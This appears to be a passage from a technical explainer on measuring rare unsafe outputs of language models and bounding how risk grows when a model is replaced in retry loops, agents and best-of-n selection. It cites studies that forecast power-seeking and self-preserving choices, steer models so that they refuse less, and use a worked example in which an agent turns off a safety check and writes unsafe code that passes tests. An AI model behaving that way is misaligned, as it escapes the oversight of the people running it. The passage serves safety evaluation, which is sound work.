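| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of questions with a harmful answer rose between 6-fold and 60-fold. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from one to 56.

The risk also varies widely between questions. Nearly three quarters of them produced no harmful answer from Phi-4 in 10,000 samples. If every question had a 1% chance of producing one, 500 samples would have been enough to get a harmful answer from over 99% of them. The comparison is rough because a greedy answer isn't a random sample, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

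Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. A comparison of greedy answers would have shown no difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With few samples, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more questions than Llama-3.1-8B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to fewer. Such a reversal can happen when one model has a high risk of answering harmfully on a few questions and the other has a low risk on many.

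In the last column, a question that produced one harmful answer counts the same as one that produced 5,000, so the percentages don't measure the risk to an ordinary user. Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, without reasoning and on single questions only, so the rates can't be applied to larger models or to agents.

### Three samples or a hundred

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared the usual way of running a safety benchmark with one that takes more samples per prompt. The study used about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by risk category, and tested four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The usual test drew three samples per prompt at temperature 0, where outputs vary least. The larger test drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50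 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

In the shallow test, 14.4% of answers were failures, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three samples. That share would have been 63% if every pair had the same failure rate, and 86% if each pair either always failed or never did. The observed share is much closer to 86%, so most of the failures came from a small number of prompts.

With more samples, models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates, and their ranking changed. Failures also occurred at temperature 0. Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rates rose with the number of samples and levelled off after about 20 to 50. But more independent samples make an estimated rate more precise without raising it on average. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise, and is easy to confuse with the failure rate. Twenty to 50 samples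 are also far too few for rare failures, because a prompt that produces no failures in 50 samples can easily have a failure rate of 1%. Broadwater doesn't report how often his judge was wrong.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A product receives many more prompts than any test contains, and some may be riskier than all the test prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to predict how much riskier those prompts will be. They measure p for each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest values.

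The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls in a straight line once that value is high enough. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

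Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value, and the straight line means that it falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

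Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their versions before safety training, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

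Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they make a model seem safer to release than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The same line can predict the total risk when n prompts each receive one answer. This risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even if each prompt's risk is low. With 1,000 test prompts, the predictions were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

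In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 answers per prompt and checked whether each contained a key word. They correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's p would exceed 0.5 three times out of four.

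They also forecast how often a model would pick a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, given 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes). The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5. That was only slightly better than the simpler method, which was off by 0.18.

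The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, and a service with billions of prompts would need several more. The method also assumes the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that this may not hold, because attackers adapt and users find new applications. In an agent, replacing the model also changes the prompts, even if the users stay the same.

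### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a tester runs m independent trials and sees no unsafe output. Values of p are ruled out at 95% confidence if they would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/m.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which allows only 2.5% on each side and gives about 3.7/m.

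By the formula for N calls, p can be at most about 0.00001 if the total risk over 1,000 calls is to stay within 1%. Setting 3/m equal to 0.00001 gives m = 300,000 clean trials. In general, the number of clean trials the tester needs is three times the number of calls, divided by the total risk the firm will accept.

Model B writes unsafe code once in 1,000 calls, so 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe output. Showing that a better model is good enough for the 1,000-call job takes 300,000 trials.

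A model that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. If its true p is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of producing no unsafe output in 300,000 trials, and if p is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A single unsafe output doesn't prove that the model is over the limit, but the tester then needs about 470,000 trials in total, with no second unsafe output, to reach the conclusion that 300,000 trials with none would have supported.

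The firm could also test whole jobs. If 300 jobs of 1,000 calls each finish without an unsafe output, the risk per job is at most 1% at the same confidence. This takes the same 300,000 calls, but the calls within a job no longer have to be independent. The test also includes situations created by the agent's own earlier actions.

In either case, the result applies to the average over the prompts or jobs that the tester drew from. An average of 0.00001 could come from one prompt in 100,000 that always produces unsafe output. Establishing the limit separately for each of Angell and colleagues' 313 questions would take 94 million samples per model. They took 10,000 samples per question, so a question that produced no unsafe output could still have p = 0.0003, which gives a 26% chance of at least one unsafe output in 1,000 calls.

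### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Most of those samples are wasted on harmless outputs. Importance sampling draws from a different model that produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the difference. Each harmful output y counts with the weight

(probability of y under the real model) / (probability of y under the unsafe model),

and the estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. For example, suppose the real model gives harmful answers with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe one with probability 0.1, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model. Among 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 0.0001. Five hundred samples from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer at all.

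Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs. They find the direction in which the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ on average, and partly remove it so that the model refuses less often. They also blend the two models' token probabilities and can switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. Both steps keep the unsafe model close to the real one, so that a few enormous weights don't make the estimate unstable.

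With 1,000 samples per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues estimated that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found a similar pattern for flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and the method helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The ordinary samples were an imprecise standard. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001 with a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. The paper prints the upper limit ten times too small. The comparison also left out every question with no harmful answer in its 10,000 samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

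Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, provided that the unsafe model can produce every harmful output that the real one can. But if the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of harm, most runs will miss it and give estimates that are too low. For example, a version of model B that refuses less often wouldn't necessarily write more code with hidden security holes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead looks for changes to the model's weights that make the rare event common. It also points out that the ideal guide would require knowing the probability that each unfinished text ends in the rare event, which is circular because the probability for an empty text is the number the tester wants to find.

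### Small changes in wording

The more efficient estimator let Angell and colleagues test how much p depends on a question's exact wording. They had Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

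If users chose among those 26 wordings at random, the average probability would be at least 0.7%, thousands of times the estimate for the original. A retry loop that rephrases its prompt after each failure also changes the probability with each attempt, so clean trials on one wording are weak evidence of how the loop will behave.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions were accurate. The split seems to have been by wording, so most questions would have had some wordings in each part. If so, the result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of the same questions, which is easier than predicting the risk of new questions.

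### Splitting the promising texts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the real model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method comes from physics, where it is used to simulate rare events such as protein folding. The model generates many texts in parallel, and at intervals the researchers pause it and make extra copies of the texts that seem to be heading for the rare event.

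Suppose there are 100 unfinished texts, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and keeps 50 texts to represent the other 98, which share a total weight of 0.98. All 100 then continue at random. If five of the 50 copies end up harmful and none of the other texts do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002. Because copying and discarding preserve each group's total weight, the estimate is right on average even if the grouping is useless.

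A useless grouping makes the estimates very erratic. One test estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would write a toxic story, which was about 0.000012, using 14,336 samples per run. About 91% of runs with random groups estimated the probability as zero, compared with at most 9% of runs with groups based on the model's internal activations early in the text and a toxicity score later. The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, while grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many.

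Even for the best version, the typical spread between runs was larger than the probability being estimated. The average over 40 runs came within a few percent of the reference value, but that was partly luck, because the reference value is uncertain. It corresponds to 13 toxic stories in just over a million samples, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.000007 to 0.00002.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' importance sampler in this test. It did worse than ordinary sampling, judging by the spread of its results, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 10 to 20 times. But the model and task were different, and a method that works well for refusals may not for toxic stories. On StrongREJECT questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the Weighted Ensemble's average estimates were closer to the reference than the importance sampler's. However, that comparison had only five runs per method,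 and for two of the three kinds of harm in the main results, the spread was about as large as ordinary sampling would have produced.

Liu and colleagues' samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about six times as common. Using the old samples, the versions of their method that used activations could recalculate the total with an error of 1% to 2%. The importance sampler missed more than half of the new total because it had concentrated on the old kind of event. A firm that discovers a new type of unsafe code would also need to recalculate under a changed definition.

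Related methods raise the threshold in stages. A one-in-a-billion probability can be the product of nine one-in-ten steps, each of which is easy to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this to inputs that trigger a particular output, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a way to score the estimates, because underestimates hide real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

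### A lower bound that is certain

Nazeri and colleagues get a guarantee by searching instead of sampling. A language model's possible outputs form a tree, with a branch for each next token, and the model gives the probability of every branch. The search follows the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. Whenever it reaches a harmful text, it adds that text's probability to a running total. The definition of harm ensures that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop following that branch and count all its continuations at once.

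The total is a lower bound on p with no statistical uncertainty, even if the search is poorly guided, because it adds up the probabilities of separate outputs that the model can produce. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, which showed only that p was below about 0.05, at 95% confidence. The search showed that p was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. At a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1.0, the lower bound was below 10⁻¹⁸, so any such result applies only to the settings tested.

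This kind of lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous. If a firm's limit is 0.00001 and the harmful texts found by the search have a total probability of 0.00002, the model has failed. The bound can't prove that a model is safe, because the search might have missed harmful texts that are far more probable than those it found. Proving safety the same way would require adding up the probabilities of harmless texts until less than 0.00001 remained, and a model can phrase a harmless answer in too many ways for that to be practical.

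Importance sampling and the Weighted Ensemble estimate p but don't provide an upper bound on it either. A run that misses the harmful outputs gives a low estimate with no sign that anything is wrong. The 3/m rule does give an upper bound, but it requires the full m ordinary trials.

### When the judge makes mistakes

None of these methods can be more accurate than the judge that decides which outputs are unsafe. If the judge flags a fraction f of safe outputs and misses a fraction g of unsafe ones, the tester measures

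p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

For common failures, the judge's false positives hardly affect the measured rate. But if the true failure rate p is 0.00001 and the judge's false-positive rate f is 0.001, the measured rate is about 100 times the true one, and 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless. Even a judge with f = 0.00001 has only a 5% chance of flagging nothing in 300,000 trials of a model that never fails.

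If the judge's false-alarm rate, f, were the same for every model and question, Angell and colleagues' results would mean it was at most about 0.00002. At a higher rate, false alarms alone would have flagged more of Olmo-3-7B's questions than the 17.9% in the table. At 0.00002, false alarms could account for only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. But f may well differ between models, because an answer that begins to help and then backs out is harder to judge than a flat refusal.

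With f = 0.001, 300,000 trials produce about 300 false alarms, which a small team can check by hand. The team can't do this for missed outputs, which are somewhere among the other 299,700. If the judge misses half of the unsafe outputs, the upper bound doubles to 6/m, so the firm needs 600,000 clean trials.

Often nobody knows g for the kind of failure that matters. Model B's unsafe programs pass the unit tests, so if a tester used those tests as the judge, g would be 1 for these programs, and the tester would never record one as a failure, however many trials they ran.

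## Which guarantees survive repetition?

On the hard task, replacing model A with model B makes 91% of a retry loop's results unsafe, even though the models differ on only one call in 1,000. The probability of a correct program on that task is just 0.0001, so a shift of 0.001 is ten times as large. Total variation distance limits the absolute change in a probability, but not the change relative to its original value.

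### Limiting the ratio

A relative bound limits the factor by which any probability can change. Model B is within a factor e^ε of model A if, on every input and for every set S of outputs,

e^(−ε) × A(S) ≤ B(S) ≤ e^ε × A(S).

A factor of 1.1 corresponds to an ε of about 0.095.

In a retry loop, the chance of an unsafe result is u, the chance of an unsafe accepted output per try, times the average number of tries. Under the relative bound, u can rise by at most a factor e^ε. The acceptance rate u + c can fall by at most the same factor, so the loop makes at most e^ε times as many tries on average. Therefore

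P(unsafe result with B) ≤ e^(2ε) × P(unsafe result with A).

This holds for any cap on the number of tries, or with no cap, as long as each try starts fresh. The same argument, with u + v in place of u, also covers lasting harm from rejected tries.

Suppose model A writes unsafe code that passes the tests once in 100,000 calls on the hard task, instead of never, so u = 0.00001. With c = 0.0001, its uncapped loop returns unsafe code in 9.1% of jobs. A new model within a factor of 1.1 could at worst raise u to 0.000011 and lower c to about 0.000091, which would raise that share to 10.8%. The bound is 1.21 × 9.1%, or 11.0%. The expected-calls bound is looser, at 17.4%, because the total variation distance between the two models is about 0.000009 and A makes 9,091 tries on average.

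If the chance u of an unsafe output on one call rises by at most a factor of e^ε, then so does the chance of at least one unsafe output in N independent calls with the same inputs. The first unsafe output comes on call k with probability u(1 − u)^(k−1). When u rises, the first factor grows by at most a factor of e^ε and the second does not grow. The chance of at least one unsafe output is the sum of these probabilities from k = 1 to N, so it also grows by at most a factor of e^ε. For example, raising u by 10%, from 0.00001 to 0.000011, raises the risk from 0.995% to 1.094% over 1,000 calls, and from 63.2% to 66.7% over 100,000.

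A relative bound limits only how much the new loop can differ from the old one. If the old loop is unsafe in half of its jobs, a factor of 1.21 allows the new one to be unsafe in 60%.

### Where the idea comes from

Relative bounds come from differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, state the usual definition. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of results,

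P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

This definition covers both kinds of bound if we replace the two databases with two models. Setting ε to 0 gives the total variation bound, and setting δ to 0 gives the relative bound.

In *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018), Liu and Talwar proved the e^(2ε) result for an algorithm that retries until an output's score reaches a threshold. They wanted to train a machine-learning model many times with different settings and publish a good one, without giving up much more privacy than a single training run does. They also showed that the 2 in the exponent is unavoidable, even in simple cases.

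### When inputs depend on earlier outputs

Suppose an agent's first call turns off a safety check with probability 0.1, and if the check is off, its second call writes unsafe code with probability 0.1. The probability that both happen is 1%. If the new model raises each probability by a factor of 1.1, the combined probability rises to 1.21%, a factor of 1.1². The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if each call's probabilities can change by a factor of up to e^ε, the probability of a run of N calls can change by a factor of up to e^(Nε).

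The basic composition rule in differential privacy adds up the ε of each step, so a factor of 1.1 per call can grow to 2.6 over ten calls and to about 13,800 over 100. Liu and Talwar also mention a refined rule, advanced composition. For small ε, the total ε under this rule grows roughly as √N over N calls, but the guarantee then includes a small additive δ.

The e^(2ε) bound for retries therefore doesn't apply to agents that put error messages from failed tries into the next prompt. The composition rule applies instead, and the guarantee weakens with every try.

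### New behaviour and rare outputs

The running example fails the relative test. Model A never writes unsafe code that passes, while model B sometimes does. Multiplying A's zero probability by any finite factor still gives zero, so the relative distance is infinite.

Allowing an additive δ of 0.001 makes the definition hold again, but repetition increases δ. Liu and Talwar analyse a loop that gives up with probability γ after each failed try, and so makes at most 1/γ tries on average. Their theorem shows that the additive part grows to 3e^(2ε) × δ/γ, which is 0.36 when δ = 0.001, γ = 0.01 and the factor e^ε is 1.1. If the loop never gives up, γ is 0 and the theorem no longer limits the additive part.

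A tester would also struggle to confirm a small factor for rare outputs. The tester needs about 850 unsafe outputs from each of two models to estimate the ratio between their rates of unsafe code to within 10% at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.00001, that takes 85 million calls per model. Showing that one model's rate is below 0.00001 takes 300,000 calls with no unsafe code.

If the models' weights are available, an engineer can compute the exact probability of any text under both models. But small ratios multiply over a long text. If each of 500 tokens is 1.01 times as likely under one model as under the other, the whole text is about 145 times as likely. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before sampling, and if the two models drop different tokens, the relative distance is infinite.

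A firm that cares only about unsafe results doesn't need the bound for every set of outputs. For retries, it is enough that unsafe accepted outputs don't become much more common and that accepted outputs overall don't become much rarer. A model that writes correct code ten times as often passes this test, even though its relative distance from the old model is large.

### Relative distance over many steps

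*Generalized bisimulation metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Gebler and colleagues, 2014) defines a bisimulation pseudometric that keeps the recursive definition but compares two probabilities x and y by their ratio, using |ln x − ln y| instead of |x − y|. The distance is still zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. For two systems whose only choices are random, the distance also limits the ratio between the probabilities they give to any set of action sequences.

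Ordinary distance and ratio-based distance can give different answers about which pair of systems is closer. In one example, two processes end in "no" rather than "ok" with probabilities 0.1 and 0.001. The ordinary distance between them is 0.099, but one probability is 100 times the other. In a second pair, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. Their ordinary distance is 0.5, about five times as large as the first pair's, but the ratio is only 3.5.

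Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the standard non-recursive ways of combining processes are also non-expansive for the relative distance. In a pipeline or a parallel pair, the distances of the parts add up, and in a choice only the largest distance counts. They left the (ε, δ) version to future work, and *Bisimilarity Distances for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018) addressed it.

A loop can make the relative distance infinite even if it only repeats the same step. The two beeping machines continue with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5001 after each beep. Each extra beep multiplies the ratio between their probabilities of getting that far by 1.0002. The ratio therefore grows without limit and the relative distance is infinite, although the ordinary bisimulation distance is only 0.0002. But the ratio takes about 3,500 beeps to reach 2, and neither machine has a realistic chance of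 lasting that long.

### Counting how often a program uses its input

When a system has to tolerate new behaviour, its owner can still use the total variation bound Nδ and try to limit N. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) presents a programming language that works out a count like N before the program runs.

Each variable in the language carries a number r, which allows the program's output to change by up to r times as much as the variable does. A function that returns the pair (x, x) needs r = 2, because it uses x twice and any change in x shows up in both copies. If several inputs change by s₁, s₂ and so on, the output changes by at most

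r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …

The distance between two functions is the largest distance between their outputs on the same input, so a model can be treated as an input to the program that uses it. If models A and B are δ apart, replacing A with B in a program that uses the model N times changes the program's output by at most Nδ. Reed and Pierce compare random outputs by the ratio of their probabilities, which gives a bound of Nε, but the same counting works for total variation.

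The language has two kinds of pair. If the rest of the program can use both halves, the changes in the two halves add up. If it can use only one half, such as one of two alternative plans, only the larger change counts.

A recursive function may call itself any number of times, so the language gives it infinite sensitivity to any outside variable it uses. But a function that handles each element of a list once still has a sensitivity of 1 to the list, because the distance between two lists of equal length is the sum of the distances between their elements. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* extends the language so that a sensitivity can depend on values in the program, such as a number of rounds the user supplies.

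These types don't fit most current agents, because the number of calls depends on the model's outputs during the run, so a compiler can't determine it from the program's text.

### Call budgets

A call budget enforces the count while the agent runs. Every call goes through a counter, which refuses further calls once the total reaches N. To keep the whole job within distance D of the old system, the model can then differ per call by

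δ = 1 − (1 − D)^(1/N), or about D/N.

Gebler and colleagues also work backwards from a whole system to its parts. For an agent, the budget fixes N in the software, so the firm doesn't have to predict how the new model will behave.

A budget can also allow a much larger tolerance while affecting few jobs. In the earlier example, where 99% of jobs took 10 calls and the rest got stuck, the average was about 110 calls, so keeping the change within 1% requires a δ of about 0.00009. If the firm stops every job at 100 calls, which affects only the stuck jobs, the average falls to 10.9 and δ can be about 0.0009.

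Sub-agents must share one budget. *Arbitrary Functors as Modalities in a Linear Calculus* (2026) restates a rule from Reed and Pierce's system that lets a variable with an allowance of p + q become two copies, one with p and the other with q. Similarly, an agent with 1,000 calls left could give 600 to one sub-agent and 400 to another. If each sub-agent received 1,000 instead, the total budget could double with every round of splitting.

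The counter must also include calls that are easy to overlook, such as automatic retries inside a software library. A budget for each job doesn't limit the total over many jobs. If each job is allowed a 1% chance of differing from the old system, 100 out of 10,000 jobs may differ.

Like any cap on retries, a budget also leaves the unsafe share of accepted programs unchanged.

### Stopping at random

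Best-of-n sampling weakens relative bounds more than retrying does. Liu and Talwar show that if the probability of each output in a single draw changes by a factor of at most e^ε, its probability of being selected as the best of a fixed number n of draws can change by a factor of up to e^(nε). Papernot and Steinke confirm that no smaller factor works in general. A low-scoring output is selected only if none of the n draws scores higher, so its chance of selection depends on a product of n probabilities, each of which can change.

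For example, suppose unsafe outputs have a probability of 0.1% and rank just below the safest 10%, with n = 100. A factor of 1.1 could raise their probability to 0.11% and lower the probability of the safe outputs ranked above them from 10% to 9.1%. The chance of selecting an unsafe output then roughly triples, but only from 0.0003% to 0.0008%. In every case, the factor-n bound limits the new risk to n × e^ε times the old model's risk on a single call.

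Liu and Talwar replace the fixed n with a random one. After each draw, their algorithm stops with probability γ and returns the best output so far. Let p be the probability of a particular output on one draw, p₀ the probability of a higher-scoring output, and p₁ = p₀ + p. The algorithm returns that output with probability

γp / ((p₀(1 − γ) + γ) × (p₁(1 − γ) + γ)).

The numerator and each of the two brackets can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the result can change by a factor of at most e^(3ε), however many draws the algorithm makes on average.

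With random stopping at γ = 0.01 in the same example, the change of model multiplies the risk by 1.3 instead of 3. But the old model's risk rises to 0.083%, nearly 300 times as high as with exactly 100 draws, because some runs stop after only a few draws.

Papernot and Steinke found that choosing the number of draws from other distributions gives different trade-offs. With a logarithmic distribution, which makes very small numbers more likely, the probability of any result can change by at most a factor of e^(2ε). By their formula, if the average is ten draws, the selected output ranks on average at the 75th percentile of the model's outputs with the logarithmic distribution, compared with the 83rd for Liu and Talwar's rule and the 91st for exactly ten draws. With the logarithmic distribution, the system stops after a single draw 27% of the time.

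In retry loops, random stopping limits how much the chance of returning nothing can change. A fixed cap on tries keeps the chance of an unsafe result within a factor of e^(2ε), but the chance of returning nothing can change much more. If the new model's acceptance rate falls from 50% to 45.5%, the chance that 20 tries all fail rises almost sixfold, though it is still tiny. If the loop instead gives up with a fixed probability after each failure, the chance of every possible outcome, including returning nothing, stays within a factor of e^(2ε). Liu and Talwar assume that outsiders see only the final output, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who can also see how many tries it took.

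An agent that stops with probability γ after every call makes at most 1/γ calls on average, so the expected-calls bound limits the total change to δ/γ. But with γ = 0.01, a job that needs 500 calls would finish only 0.7% of the time, and restarting the agent until the job was done would bring the risk back.

Discounting by λ = 1 − γ gives the same kind of bound mathematically, but the agent keeps running and its late failures get little weight in the bound.

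### Testing the models inside the loop

A firm can avoid most of these calculations by running its real system with each model and comparing the results. The firm then doesn't need a distance that holds on every input, because the system produces its own inputs, including any that depend on the new model's earlier outputs. The test also measures the actual change, which may be much smaller than the worst case.

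Three uncapped jobs with model B on the hard task take about 2,700 calls and return three programs. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is unsafe. A reviewer could discover this by reading just those programs, but would have to look for security holes that the unit tests miss. On the easy task, the firm would need to run about 900 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe result.

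Comparing failure rates takes more jobs when the old system also fails. If both versions produce a bad result in 2% of jobs, the firm needs about 1,100 jobs with each to show, at 95% confidence, that the new rate is at most one percentage point higher. The number of jobs needed doesn't depend on how many calls each job makes, but the cost of running them does.

The result covers only the loop the firm tested. If an engineer raises the cap on tries from ten to 1,000, model B's risk on the hard task goes from 1.0% to 60.7%. A new checker, a different prompt or a harder mix of jobs can also make the old result irrelevant. The test also covers only the kinds of failure the reviewers look for, while a bound on total variation covers every kind.

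Some harm may appear only with real customers, so the firm can start by sending the new model a small random share of live jobs. This limits the change in the whole service to that share.

### The guarantees compared

In the table, a power of e is the largest factor by which the chance of an unsafe result can grow. An expression with δ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new systems' results.

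| Guarantee | N calls | Retry until accepted | Best of n | Loop with no end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance δ per call | Nδ | δ × average number of tries | nδ | No useful limit |
| Factor e^ε per call | e^ε for at least one unsafe output if the inputs are fixed; e^(Nε) if they depend on earlier outputs | e^(2ε) if each try starts fresh | e^(nε) | No limit in general |
| Budget of N calls, distance δ per call | Nδ | Nδ, but the unsafe share of accepted outputs stays the same | nδ, if n is within the budget | Nδ, because the budget ends the loop |
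| Random stopping with probability γ | δ/γ, with a random number of calls | e^(2ε), including for the chance of giving up | e^(3ε), with a random number of draws | δ/γ, but long jobs rarely finish |
| Discount factor λ, distance δ per call | At most Nδ, with less weight on late calls | Little weight on late tries | nδ if all draws happen in one step | δ/(1 − λ), with almost no weight on late failures |
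| Test inside the loop | Measured for the tested N | Measured for the tested checker and cap | Measured for the tested scorer and n | Measured only up to the tested length |
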